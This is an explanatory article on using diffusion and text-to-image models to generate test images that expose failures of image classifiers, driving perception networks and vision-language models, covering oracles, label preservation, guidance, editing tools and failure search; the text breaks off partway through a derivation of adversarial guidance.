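# Diffusion and text-to-image models as generators of test images for vision systems

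## What is a generated test image and how is it made?

A generated test image is a picture made or edited with a generative model to test another model, called the system under test. That system may be an image classifier, which names the object in a photograph, or the part of a driving system that finds the road and the people on it. Since about 2023, many testers have made these images with diffusion models, the family of image generators that includes Stable Diffusion.

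Developers usually test a classifier without generating images. They split a labelled collection of photographs, train on one part and measure accuracy on a held-out part. That accuracy applies only to photographs like those in the collection. If they were all taken on clear days, an accuracy of 95 per cent doesn't measure how well the classifier works in fog, and collecting and labelling new photographs in fog takes time and money. Riccio and Tonella (2022) write in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that developers often cannot obtain a large, representative and correctly labelled test set, or can do so only with great effort.

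A generator makes fog cheap, but the new image arrives without a correct answer. Whatever supplies that answer is the oracle, and the difficulty of finding one for an image that no person has labelled is the oracle problem. Most test generators get round it with a seed: a starting image, or a numerical code for one, whose correct answer the tester already knows. The tester changes the seed and carries its answer over to the result. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, put the goal of the exercise in one line:

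oracle(X′) ≠ φ(X′)

Here X′ is the generated image and φ(X′) is the output of the system under test. The right-hand side takes a fraction of a second to compute. The left-hand side is usually the seed's label, and the test is valid only if that label is still correct for X′.

### One digit and one street

A generated image can fail to match its expected label. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) shows three generated images that a handwritten-digit classifier got "wrong". The first has the expected label 9, and a person still reads it as a 9. A person reads the second as a different digit from its label. The third is not a digit at all.

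Two properties, validity and label preservation, separate these cases. An image is valid if people recognise it as belonging to the domain that the system under test is meant to handle; Riccio and Tonella ask whether a person can confidently give it a label from that domain. An image preserves its label if it still shows the class or scene structure that its recorded label states. A genuine failure is a wrong output on an image with both properties, so only the first of the three digits counts. On the second, the classifier may well have been right.

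Validity is a weaker requirement than realism. Riccio and Tonella point out that a digitally altered dog can look very odd and still be recognisable as an animal. They also explain why invalid inputs are a worse problem for image classifiers than for ordinary software. A square-root function can reject a negative number with an error message, but an animal classifier given a picture of a car returns the name of some animal without raising an error. An invalid image therefore looks like any other failure in the test results.

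Suppose the seed is now a photograph taken from a car, showing a straight road and a pedestrian at the kerb in midday light. Its label has several parts, and which ones matter depends on the system under test. For lane-keeping systems, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, require an edited road to keep its direction, lanes, length and width, but let the scenery change. An edit that removes the pedestrian would meet that requirement but make the image invalid as a test of pedestrian detection.

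A vision system can behave differently on a generated picture of fog than in real fog, even if the picture is valid and correctly labelled. This difference between a system's behaviour on artificial inputs and in the real conditions they represent is called the reality gap. It is older than diffusion models, and Baresi and colleagues cite it as a known weakness of driving simulators, which use game engines to render scenery.

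### Why older methods left room

The first test generators for image classifiers changed pixels directly. DeepXplore covers part of the seed image with a patch of random pixels or brightens the whole image, while DLFuzz adds faint noise. Keeping the change small helps ensure that the seed's label still applies, but it also limits the tests to images close to the seed. Riccio and Tonella consider the results more useful for security testing than for functional testing, because such corruptions rarely occur unless the camera is faulty. Making larger pixel changes doesn't solve the problem, since almost all combinations of pixel values depict nothing.

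Learned generators avoid that waste by working on a latent vector, a short numerical code in which small changes correspond to changes of shape, pose or colour. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder network compresses an image into the code and a decoder rebuilds it. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random codes into images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. Both do well on digits but have had more trouble with varied photographs. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) judged that GANs' good results were mostly confined to data of limited variety and that VAEs produced worse images than GANs. Weissl and colleagues also cite these limitations as the reason earlier generative testing used simple datasets.

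Maryam and colleagues generated 100 seeds with each type of model and counted how many the classifier under test recognised as the intended class. On handwritten digits, the VAE and the GAN each reached 99 and the diffusion model 87. On teddy bears, a class from the ImageNet photograph collection, the VAE fell to 14, while the GAN reached 85 and the diffusion model 87. The GAN did nearly as well as the diffusion model on teddy bears, but training it took 15 days on one graphics card. The diffusion model had already been trained on a huge general collection, and adjusting it for the chosen classes took half an hour. However, it was slower at generating images, taking about two seconds for each one compared with a fiftieth of a second for the GAN.

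### How a diffusion model makes a picture

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training begins with a real image x_0, treated as a long list of numbers, and mixes it with noise:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The symbol ε stands for random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each number in the image. The step t runs from 1 to T, and a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0. It is the product (1 − β_1)(1 − β_2)…(1 − β_t), where each β is the small amount of noise added at one step. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule, the image and the noise have roughly equal weights at step 250 (0.72 and 0.69). The image's weight is 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000, so the result is almost pure noise by then. The formula gives the noisy image at any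 step in one calculation.

A neural network ε_θ then learns to predict the noise from the mixture. Training minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

over random images, steps and draws of noise. This is just the squared error of the guess. In the basic version nothing in it refers to a label, and the network learns what images in general look like.

To make a new picture, the program runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise and, for each t from T down to 1, computes

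x_(t−1) = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − a_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t · z

Each step subtracts part of the predicted noise and rescales the result. Every step except the last then adds a little fresh noise z of size σ_t. Only broad shapes are visible while the image is still mostly noise, so the early steps determine the layout and the later steps add the texture.

Running diffusion on every pixel takes a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues moved the process into a compressed space. An encoder E turns the image into a latent z = E(x), the diffusion runs on z with the same loss, and a decoder D turns the finished latent back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a latent of 64 by 64 positions (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023, *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). With four numbers at each position, the latent has 16,384 numbers,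 compared with 786,432 for the image.

The compression is meant to discard only detail that a person would not notice was missing, but its loss may still affect the system under test. Even before any edit, encoding and decoding an image x produces an image D(E(x)) that differs slightly from x. This difference is one source of artefacts, which are traces of the generation process, visible or not, that a real photograph of the same scene would lack.

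A text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the encoder from CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a common space so that matching ones lie close together. Cross-attention layers in the denoising network then connect the prompt to the image. For each position in the image, they compute how strongly it matches each prompt vector and add a mixture of text information weighted accordingly. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q comes from the image, K and V come from the text, and d is the dimension of the vectors being compared. The word "pedestrian" therefore makes pedestrian-like shapes more likely, but it doesn't guarantee exactly one person at a given spot.

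Diffusion and flow matching are now the dominant types of image generator, according to *Instance-Specific Classifier-Free Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion/Flow-Based Editing* (Atrash and Tirer, 2026). A flow matching model learns, at every point, which direction to move between noise and data. Prompts and guidance work in much the same way in both types.

### Guidance and its price

Left to itself, a text-to-image model follows its prompt rather loosely. Guidance is a term that the program adds at each denoising step to push the image towards a prompt, a class or another goal. The usual form comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the condition (a class label in their experiments, a prompt in a text-to-image model) for a random 10 or 20 per cent of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a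 condition c and with an empty one, ∅. When generating, the program computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅))

When the scale s is 1, the result is the ordinary conditional prediction. When s is above 1, the step goes past that prediction, in the direction that separates images matching the prompt from images in general.

Raising s makes each image a clearer example of what the condition names, but also makes the images more alike. Ho and Salimans measured this on ImageNet with two scores. The Inception score, which is higher when a standard classifier labels the images confidently, rose from 82 without guidance to 421 at s = 5. The Fréchet distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, was lowest at a mild s = 1.3, where it was 2.4, and rose to 21.5 at s = 5. Strongly guided images also had saturated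 colours. A high s therefore makes an image more likely to show the class on its label, but it also produces more typical, easily classified images, while testers usually want less typical images that are harder to classify.

In editing, the scale also affects how much of the original image is kept. Atrash and Tirer ran two editing methods over 700 images at 25 scales. On average, higher scales brought the result closer to the prompt and took it further from the original. For each image, they then picked the scale whose result stayed closest to the original while matching the prompt within 2 per cent of the default setting's score. On a standard measure, visual distance from the original fell from 0.258 to 0.147 for one method and from 0.246 to 0.158 for the other. Default settings therefore change many pictures much more than the requested edit needs, and each unneeded change to a test image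 could make its label wrong.

An older form of guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), uses a separate classifier to steer image generation. Testers can replace that classifier with the system under test to steer generation towards images that the system gets wrong.

### Tools for a controlled change

Changing only the prompt is a poor way to edit an image. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) observe in *InstructPix2Pix* that "a picture of a cat" and "a picture of a black cat" can produce two quite different cats. A tester who wants the same street in different weather has to base the new image on the original.

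The simplest way to tie the new image to the photograph is to add noise to the photograph only part of the way and then denoise it under a new prompt, a method known as SDEdit. More noise preserves less of the photograph. At step 250 of the schedule above, much of the street is still there, but at step 500 rather little remains. Brooks and colleagues found that SDEdit handles changes of style reasonably well but has trouble keeping an object's identity when the change is large. Instead of adding random noise, inversion calculates the noise that would lead the model back to the photograph, then generates a new image from it with an altered prompt. DDPM inversion reduces the limitations of the earlier DDIM inversion by storing a separate noise map for many steps. Some flow-based editors don't convert the image to noise at all and instead move it directly from the source description towards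 the target.

Instruction editing takes a photograph and a command such as "make it foggy". Brooks and colleagues trained InstructPix2Pix for this on some 450,000 before-and-after pairs, every one of them generated: a language model wrote the instructions and Stable Diffusion drew the pictures. It has two guidance scales, one for the image I and one for the instruction T:

ε̃ = ε(∅, ∅) + s_I · (ε(I, ∅) − ε(∅, ∅)) + s_T · (ε(I, T) − ε(I, ∅))

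A higher s_I keeps the result closer to the original photograph, and a higher s_T makes it follow the instruction more strongly. Brooks and colleagues recommend 1 to 1.5 for s_I and 5 to 10 for s_T, but found it best to adjust both for each picture, which is hard to do for a test set of thousands. *SynCDR* (2024), which used the tool to turn bird photographs into paintings, includes an example at s_I = 1 in which the result no longer shows the same kind of bird. The failures that Brooks and colleagues print include excessive changes and edits to the wrong object. An edit can also add plausible details that the instruction did not mention. When Brooks and colleagues added boats to a lake, for example, wind ripples appeared on the water. Such details may be welcome in a test image, since fog without its side effects looks false, but no label records them.

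Inpainting leaves a chosen part of the picture unchanged. The tester supplies a mask that defines this part, and the generator repaints only the rest. Baresi and colleagues use it to protect the road. Their seed images come from a simulator, which provides the exact road pixels. With a real photograph, a person or a segmentation model (one that assigns a class to every pixel) has to draw the mask, and may draw it wrongly. Because the old road can look out of place in its new surroundings, they also tried a refinement step that adds some noise to the whole picture and denoises it again. This improves the blend, but the road is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

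Giving the generator an edge map of the original image helps keep the road in place during refinement. ControlNet, built by Zhang and colleagues, makes this possible. It freezes the diffusion model and makes a trainable copy of its encoding layers, which takes an edge map, a depth map or a segmentation map as an extra input. The connecting layers start with all their weights at zero, so the combined model initially behaves exactly like the original, and the map's influence grows during training. Depth maps suit weather particularly well because fog thickens with distance. *Diffusion Models for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) describes taking the depth map from a clear picture and using it with a text prompt to generate the difficult conditions.

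To measure how faithfully generated images follow a segmentation map, Zhang and colleagues ran a segmentation model over the images and compared the recovered map with the original. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area, so 1 is perfect) was 0.35, against 0.58 for real photographs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ControlNet++*, repeated the test with another segmentation model and got 0.33 against 0.51. Using this comparison as a training signal, they raised the score for generated images to 0.44, still below the photographs. Some of the gap may come from the segmentation models, which were trained on real photographs and may do worse on generated images. But some of it comes from the images themselves, since the older methods often added visible picture frames where the map had only wall.

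Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the generator rather than individual pictures. A tester may need images that a general model generates poorly, but retraining the whole model on a small collection risks damaging what it already does well. LoRA freezes each chosen table of weights W and learns only a correction B·A, the product of two thin tables. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the thin tables are 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, LoRA learns 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Maryam and colleagues used LoRA to adapt Stable Diffusion to digits, house numbers, small colour photographs and two ImageNet classes. The adaptation to digits was imperfect, with 87 of 100 seeds recognised, and they suspect that the model had trouble with greyscale pictures because it was trained on colour ones.

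### From a clear day to fog

The earlier street photograph shows a straight road at midday, with tree shadows across it and a pedestrian some way ahead stepping off the kerb. The recorded label is a box around the pedestrian, and the test is of a pedestrian detector. The tester wants the same scene in fog, and could lose the label at each of these points.

1. The encoder compresses the photograph. Each position in the latent covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, so a distant figure ten pixels tall occupies one or two positions. It may come back as a post.

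2. The program adds noise, or inverts the photograph. Changing the light over a whole street takes a lot of noise, and at a level where the edges of the road still show through, a small figure may not.

3. The prompt describes "a street in thick fog". It mentions no pedestrian, so nothing in the text helps to keep one. If the tester adds "with a pedestrian", the model may draw a second person somewhere else, and the label has no box for that one. Brooks and colleagues list counting among the known weaknesses of such models.

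4. The tester raises the guidance scale until the fog is obvious, and the fog closes over the figure. Real fog hides people too, which makes this case harder than the others. The photographed street did have a pedestrian in it, yet nobody looking at the new picture could find one, so by the definition above the label is gone. A tester has to settle beforehand how faint a figure may become before its box stops counting.

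5. The mask or the edge map protects the wrong things. A mask for the road leaves the pedestrian in the area that the generator repaints. An edge map may hold the pedestrian's outline, but it also holds the outlines of the tree shadows, which fog would dissolve, and the generator can turn those into kerbs or lane markings.

6. The decoder turns the latent back into pixels and fills in fine detail as it goes. A faint upright shape could become a person or a signpost at this stage, whatever it was before.

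The tester then attaches the old box to the new picture and runs the detector, which reports no pedestrian. If a person can still make out the figure in the fog, the detector has failed. If the edit removed the figure, the detector is correct and the label is wrong.

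## How are written descriptions used to find what a classifier gets wrong?

Testers often don't know beforehand which conditions a classifier handles badly, so they have to search for them. With a text-to-image model, they can search by varying a written description. The model generates images from each description, and the classifier labels them. If accuracy drops on "a dog in snow" but not on "a dog", the testers have a readable description of where the classifier fails, which they can use to look for real photographs of the same thing.

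Most of these methods have no seed photograph, so the label comes from the prompt too. Any picture generated from "a photo of a dog" gets the label "dog", whether or not the generator drew one. For a class y and a condition z, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, estimate the classifier's error as

R(z) ≈ (1/n) · Σ L(f(x_i), y)

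Here x_1 to x_n are pictures generated from a prompt that names the class y and the condition z, f is the classifier, and the loss L is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to y. A condition with a high R(z) is a systematic error, provided people still recognise the class. A few badly drawn pictures can distort an average, so Metzen and colleagues use the median instead.

### From failures back to descriptions

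*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) takes its descriptions from the classifier's failures instead of a list of conditions. It tests a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on ImageNet. First, Google's text-to-image model Imagen generates many pictures from a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The classifier labels them, and the program keeps only gross errors, where none of the top three predictions is the right class or a close relative of it in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by kind. The program groups these errors by wrong answer and visual similarity. A captioning model, Flamingo, then describes each group in short sentences.

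Each caption is only a guess about the cause, so the program uses Imagen to generate new pictures from it and checks whether the failure rate goes up. It also tries the caption's sentences one at a time and drops adjectives to find a shorter description that still produces the error.

The classifier labelled flies as bees in about 14 of every million images generated from a plain prompt. Adding "it is on a flower" to the prompt raised the rate roughly 500-fold, to 0.72 per cent. The classifier mistook crayfish for a chainlink fence in 1.73 per cent of images when the prompt placed them in a net, and in 0.00047 per cent when it didn't. Measuring such low rates takes a huge number of images. Wiles and colleagues kept generating until they had 20 errors of the chosen kind, which took 1.4 million images of flies with the plain prompt but only 2,800 with the flower prompt.

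The plain generated pictures were much easier for the classifier than real photographs. It failed on 0.48 per cent of the generated flies and 0.93 per cent of the generated crayfish, compared with 8 and 18 per cent in ImageNet's own test images. The absolute rates are therefore a poor guide to real use, and the useful result is the difference between two prompts. Drawing errors also matter when failure rates are this low. In a check of 2,000 pictures from 200 classes, 3.95 per cent didn't show the right class and 1.45 per cent showed something from the wrong WordNet family, both more than the classifier's failure rate on plain flies.

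To see whether Imagen's style caused the failures, Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly test with DALL-E 2. Among 30 pictures for each prompt, the number labelled "bee" rose from zero to nine. They then tested real photographs from Google Image Search, using 30 per query. Adding "on flower" raised the number of flies labelled "bee" from zero to two, and adding "in net" raised the number of crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" from zero to four. Those numbers are too small to establish much, but a larger check covered 36 more pairs of classes, using the first 100 search results for each description and five separately trained ResNet-50s. This table shows how often the classifiers gave the particular wrong answer before and after adding the description, for four of the pairs.

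| Class and wrong answer | Added description | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin as hummingbird | flying | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.1% → 10.3% |
| African chameleon as agama | orange and white, holding a stick | 0.15% → 1.01% | 1.7% → 4.4% |
| Lighthouse as submarine | on a small island at the horizon | 0.041% → 12.5% | 0.4% → 2.7% |
| Lighter as candle | with a flame coming out | 5.37% → 41.67% | 0.7% → 2.6% |

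Six of the 36 pairs behaved like this. For the other 30, the classifiers never gave the expected wrong answer on real photographs, with or without the description. Wiles and colleagues presume that 100 images were too few, which is reasonable where the error rate on generated pictures was around 1 per cent, but does not explain the envelopes well. The classifier mistook a white envelope with a red dot for a ping-pong ball in 75 per cent of generated pictures, so 100 real ones should have produced at least some errors. Either the search engine returned other kinds of envelope, or the error is specific to generated pictures.

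The search can also stop at a weak explanation. For Persian cats labelled "snow leopard", it found "the background is green", but prompts with that description led to the error only 0.0032 per cent of the time. With a prompt for a cat walking in snow, the error rate was 0.016 per cent, five times as high. Plain prompts rarely produce a Persian cat in snow, so a search that starts from them is unlikely to find that failure.

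### Matching the pictures to the dataset

A class name in a prompt can introduce an unintended change to the images. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier got only 2 per cent of the pictures right. The low accuracy isn't necessarily due to the grass, because ImageNet's plates usually have food on them and Stable Diffusion's were almost all empty.

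Their remedy is to teach the generator a new word for each class, using a method called Textual Inversion. It leaves all the generator's weights as they are and adds one made-up word, S, to the vocabulary. It then adjusts the vector v that stands for S so that the generator becomes as good as possible at denoising the dataset's own photographs of that class:

v* = argmin over v of the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, "a photo of a S")‖²

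This is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, but only v is updated. Vendrow and colleagues learned 1,000 such words, one for each ImageNet class, and could then use them in prompts like "a photo of a S in the grass".

With the learned word for "plate", the classifier's accuracy was 90 per cent on ordinary plates, 75 per cent on plates in grass and 6 per cent on empty plates. The researchers also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass, to check that emptiness was the problem. Without the learned word, a tester would have addressed the wrong problem by collecting more photographs of grass.

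Vendrow and colleagues used the method to compare a large set of ImageNet classifiers under 23 conditions. Classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to do better on new backgrounds, but their advantage was smaller when the lighting changed. For five of the conditions, crowd workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and marked those that showed the object or the condition. They marked generated pictures more often than pictures from Bing, both for the object and for the condition.

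CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, filtered out images that missed the object or the condition. With no condition added, 92.6 per cent of the generated pictures passed. The threshold for recognising the object was set to pass about 80 per cent of ImageNet's own photographs, so the generated pictures were again more typical than real ones. The pass rate was 59.3 per cent in fog, 48.3 per cent in rain and 29.9 per cent when the prompt added a person. A class with fewer than five surviving pictures didn't count towards the result for that condition. Some of the discarded pictures were probably bad, but thick fog also makes an object hard for CLIP to recognise, so the filter may have thrown out some of the hardest valid tests.

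### Choosing which combinations to test

Plates in grass involve one change, but some errors occur only when several conditions are present at once. Metzen and colleagues start from an operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, and turn it into a prompt template with a slot for each attribute. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so they use combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering. In its three-way form, every combination of values for any three attributes appears in at least one test, although most full combinations never appear. Testing ImageNet classifiers with 400 pictures per description, they found some descriptions of minivans that one classifier often labelled "snowplow" and others that a different classifier labelled "police van".

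Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, measured the computing time needed to test a classifier on every combination of a set of attributes. Their classifier detected whether a picture contained a dog, and was more than 99 per cent accurate on ImageNet. Three viewpoints, eight colours, two times of day, seven places and four kinds of weather make 1,344 combinations, or 1,032 without impossible ones such as a sunny night. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 until 50 for each combination had passed a check with CLIP, which sometimes took hundreds of attempts. The whole set took about 200 hours on one graphics card. The classifier's accuracy was 98 per cent for a white dog seen from the side on a sunny beach, and 66 per cent for a blue dog seen from behind in the mountains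 on a foggy night.

Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to decide what to test next. After ten random combinations, the program fits a simple formula:

accuracy ≈ b + w_viewpoint + w_colour + w_time + w_place + w_weather

Each w is the estimated effect of one value, such as "night". The program picks the untested combination that seems most likely to have low accuracy, generates its pictures, measures the real accuracy and fits the formula again. It found all of the worst tenth of combinations after testing 30 to 40 per cent of all combinations (Le Coz and colleagues give the number tested both as about 300 and as about 40 per cent). A genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates the worst combinations found so far, did somewhat worse. Combinatorial testing was hardly better than picking at random. Its three-way version chose 61 combinations, and the classifier did well on most of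 them.

That comparison is a little unfair, because combinatorial testing aims to cover the domain evenly rather than to find the lowest scores. A formula that adds up separate effects also can't represent an error that occurs only when two values are combined, such as trouble with black dogs only at night. The formula worked here because the effects mostly did add up. Le Coz and colleagues warn that the search could miss a combination that is hard for an unusual reason. The scores are also rough. With 50 pictures, a measured accuracy of 86 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

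Five attributes also describe a scene very coarsely, but ten attributes with five values each make almost 10 million combinations. At 12 minutes per combination, the speed in this experiment, one graphics card would need more than 220 years, and a card a hundred times as fast would still need about two years. Testing every pair of values would take only a few dozen combinations, but it could miss an error that occurs only when three particular values appear together.

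### Testing against a written requirement

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) derives tests from the system's requirements, each written in the form "if …, then the network shall …". The "if" part, called the precondition, describes what must be in the picture and is used as the prompt for the image generator. The "then" part, called the postcondition, limits what the network may answer and is used as the oracle, the check that decides whether the network passes.

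Virginia's driving code, for example, forbids following another vehicle too closely. Mozumder and colleagues simplify this to a rule that the network must not accelerate if there is a vehicle in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres. The law requires more distance than that and may require braking, but a network that breaks the simpler rule also breaks the law. The rule also removes the need to work out the correct acceleration for every picture, because any acceleration of zero or less passes.

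They first gave the precondition to Flux, a 12-billion-parameter text-to-image model, without extra training. The pictures looked consistent with the rule, but the camera height varied and some cars were driving in the opposite direction. To teach Flux this camera's view, they adapted it with LoRA. The training pictures were 10,885 frames from the CARLA driving simulator. Each came with a scene graph, a record of the objects in the scene and how they relate, such as "this car is in the lane to the left". A program translated the graphs into a fixed vocabulary, selected the frames that met the precondition and used the precondition as their caption. Training took about 80 minutes on one graphics card.

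The adapted Flux then generated 1,000 images from the same sentence, and the team ran the network under test, a ResNet-34 that outputs steering and acceleration, on each one. A positive acceleration counted as a failure. For this rule, fewer than 90 per cent of the tests passed. Team members looked at 30 of the failing images and found that all were realistic and that the close vehicle was generally where it should be. This is therefore a genuine failure of the network, which sometimes accelerates when a car is less than 10 metres ahead.

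The full evaluation had 23 requirements on four collections of images:

- Six concerned handwritten digits, such as a very thick 7. The classifier was 99.49 per cent accurate on ordinary tests.
- Six concerned portraits of people wearing glasses, with different hair or a hat. The classifier that looked for glasses was 90.34 per cent accurate.
- Seven were driving rules like the one above.
- Four concerned animals in ImageNet, as a separate case study with three classifiers of 85 to 87 per cent accuracy.

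Mozumder and colleagues trained a small classifier for each term in the vocabulary to check whether the pictures met their preconditions, and ran ten batches of 100 pictures per requirement through them. Across the first 19 requirements, 91.9 per cent of pictures matched. The average for driving was lower, at 82.3 per cent, and individual rules ranged from 65 to 97 per cent. Some of the mismatches were mistakes by the small classifiers. The rule with the lowest match required the car to be in the leftmost lane and outside an intersection, and three of the four rejected pictures shown in the paper clearly meet it. The researchers used the small classifiers only to measure the generator, not to remove bad pictures from the tests, so a picture without the required car could still produce a "failure".

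Their main result is that the tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements, with false positive rates below 11.5 per cent. They calculate these rates as a share of all tests, not of the failures, so a low rate doesn't mean that most of the failures are real. Another driving rule was that the car should accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. Its false positive rate was 11.3 per cent, but only about the same share of its tests had failed at all. People inspected 30 of the failing pictures and found a vehicle within 10 metres in every one, so the rule did not apply and all 30 failures were false.

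The training frames for the green-light rule had included vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, and Flux had apparently not learned the distance properly. After Mozumder and colleagues removed those frames and retrained Flux, one test in 1,000 failed, and that picture did not meet the precondition either. This rule should therefore not count among the 17. People inspected 300 pictures of failures, all from the ten cases where fewer than 90 per cent of tests passed, so the few failures under many other requirements remain unchecked.

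The rule for red and yellow lights required the network to slow down, and a very large share of the tests failed. This time the problem was the rule's wording. The pictures did show a red light, but it was often so far down the road that a driver would not need to brake yet. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding "within 25 meters" to the rule.

In the ImageNet study, a classifier passed the test for a picture of an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs if it named any bird. Pass rates ranged from 93.7 to 99.5 per cent and were lowest for insects. When all three classifiers failed on an insect, their most common answers included "daisy", and one of the pictures shows a moth sitting on a daisy. This resembles the 2022 example of a fly on a flower, but the classifiers here are much stronger. It is also debatable whether "daisy" is wrong for a picture with a daisy in it.

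### Changing what the requirement leaves out

A rule about a car ahead should hold whatever the car's colour. The generated pictures varied in colour, but the 2025 method had no systematic way to test whether colour mattered. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) adds such a test. It starts with 100 pictures that meet the precondition and for which the network gives an acceptable answer. Qwen-Image-Edit, a model that edits images from written instructions, then changes one feature that the rule doesn't mention and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. Ten edits of each picture give 1,000 tests per feature.

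The features form a tree, from general ones such as "the vehicle in front" down to its type and colour, and then to particular colours. If edits to a feature cause failures, a vision-language model (VLM), which answers in text when given images and text, compares each failing picture with its original and lists what changed. The program groups similar answers, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and uses the most common ones for the next round of edits. For the rule about following distance, this led to trucks and to blue, green and teal vehicles, although teal wasn't in the original tree.

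Counting changes in the failing pictures doesn't by itself identify a cause, since an editor that often paints cars blue would put blue at the top of the list whether or not it causes failures. The next round helps by changing only the colour. Mozumder and colleagues also report that changing the background caused no failures for four of the seven driving rules.

The same method found that dust storms caused failures in a detector of large rocks in photographs from NASA's Mars rovers. The available data contained no dust storms, so an ordinary test could not have found these failures. But dust can hide a rock, as fog can hide a pedestrian, so the result depends on how many of the edited pictures still show a rock.

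### What a prompt leaves open

Some details are hard to control even when the prompt states them. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes and Goldblum, 2025) tested five text-to-image models from the Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 families on prompts designed to expose 27 kinds of error. The models often got attributes wrong, such as the number and colour of objects. Distances in metres are harder still, as the green-light rule showed.

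A prompt also leaves most of the picture unspecified, and the generator's biases shape the rest. Le Coz and colleagues found sunglasses on a dog at the beach and an umbrella over a dog in the rain, so umbrellas may cause part of a drop in accuracy "in rain". When the prompt described a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night, nearly all the pictures were cartoons, but replacing rain with snow made them realistic. These biases can also make rare things common. By one estimate, one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but Wiles and colleagues found that 9 per cent of the generated ones were.

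Other failures can't be described in words. The classifier mistook one crayfish for a chainlink fence, and the caption for that image said the crayfish was orange, faced the camera and had two antennae. The caption was accurate, but it gave no reason to expect that a new image generated from it would cause the same error. A search over descriptions finds only failures that the captioning model can describe and the generator can draw.

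### Vision-language models as the system under test

Testers have begun to examine vision-language models (VLMs) in similar ways. A VLM answers a question about a picture, so a test also needs the correct answer to that question. *AMVICC* (2026) is closest to the method described in this section. It turns questions from MMVP, a benchmark of visual details that VLMs often get wrong, into 600 prompts for three image generators. People judge whether each picture shows what the prompt describes, and VLMs then answer the original questions about the generated pictures.

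Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, also search over combinations of attributes, but they render the pictures from 3D models instead of generating them. The VLM has to report, for example, whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. The tester sets this in the rendered scene, so the right answer is certain, whereas a generated image may not match its prompt. However, somebody has to model every object first. Their search produced a failure rate up to ten times that of random scenes.

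In *VLTEST*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) use a generative model, but it is a VQGAN, not a diffusion model. It stores a picture as a grid of codes from a fixed list, and the program replaces a common code wherever it occurs. The program also rewords the question. Across three tasks, they found between 91 and 197 failures per 1,000 combined tests, where a failure means that the VLM answered correctly after either change alone but not after both. The reworded question is text, but the change to the picture is only a swap of codes, so the test contains no written description of what changed in the picture.

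## How can generation be steered towards a classifier's errors?

Other methods use the tested classifier to guide generation, so the tester does not have to describe the failure. At each denoising step, the program uses a gradient of the classifier's output to find which small change to the image would make a chosen wrong answer more probable, then makes that change. The tester needs access to the classifier's weights, or to those of another classifier that makes similar errors.

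### From Bayes' rule to an adversarial push

A diffusion model generates an image by following the score, ∇ log p(x_t), the direction in which a noisy image x_t becomes more probable. The denoising network already provides it, because the score equals −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − a_t). In other words, removing the predicted noise makes the image more probable. To generate images of one class y, the program needs the score of p(x_t | y) instead. Bayes' rule gives

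p(x_t | y) = p(y | x_t) · p(x_t) / p(y)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and p(y) drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the image:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

In Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance, the diffusion model supplies the first term and a classifier supplies the second. In practice, the program multiplies the second term by a scale factor to strengthen it.

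The adversarial version uses two classes: the true class y, which the prompt names, and a wrong class ỹ, which the tested classifier f is supposed to report. If the two are independent once the image is known, the same steps give

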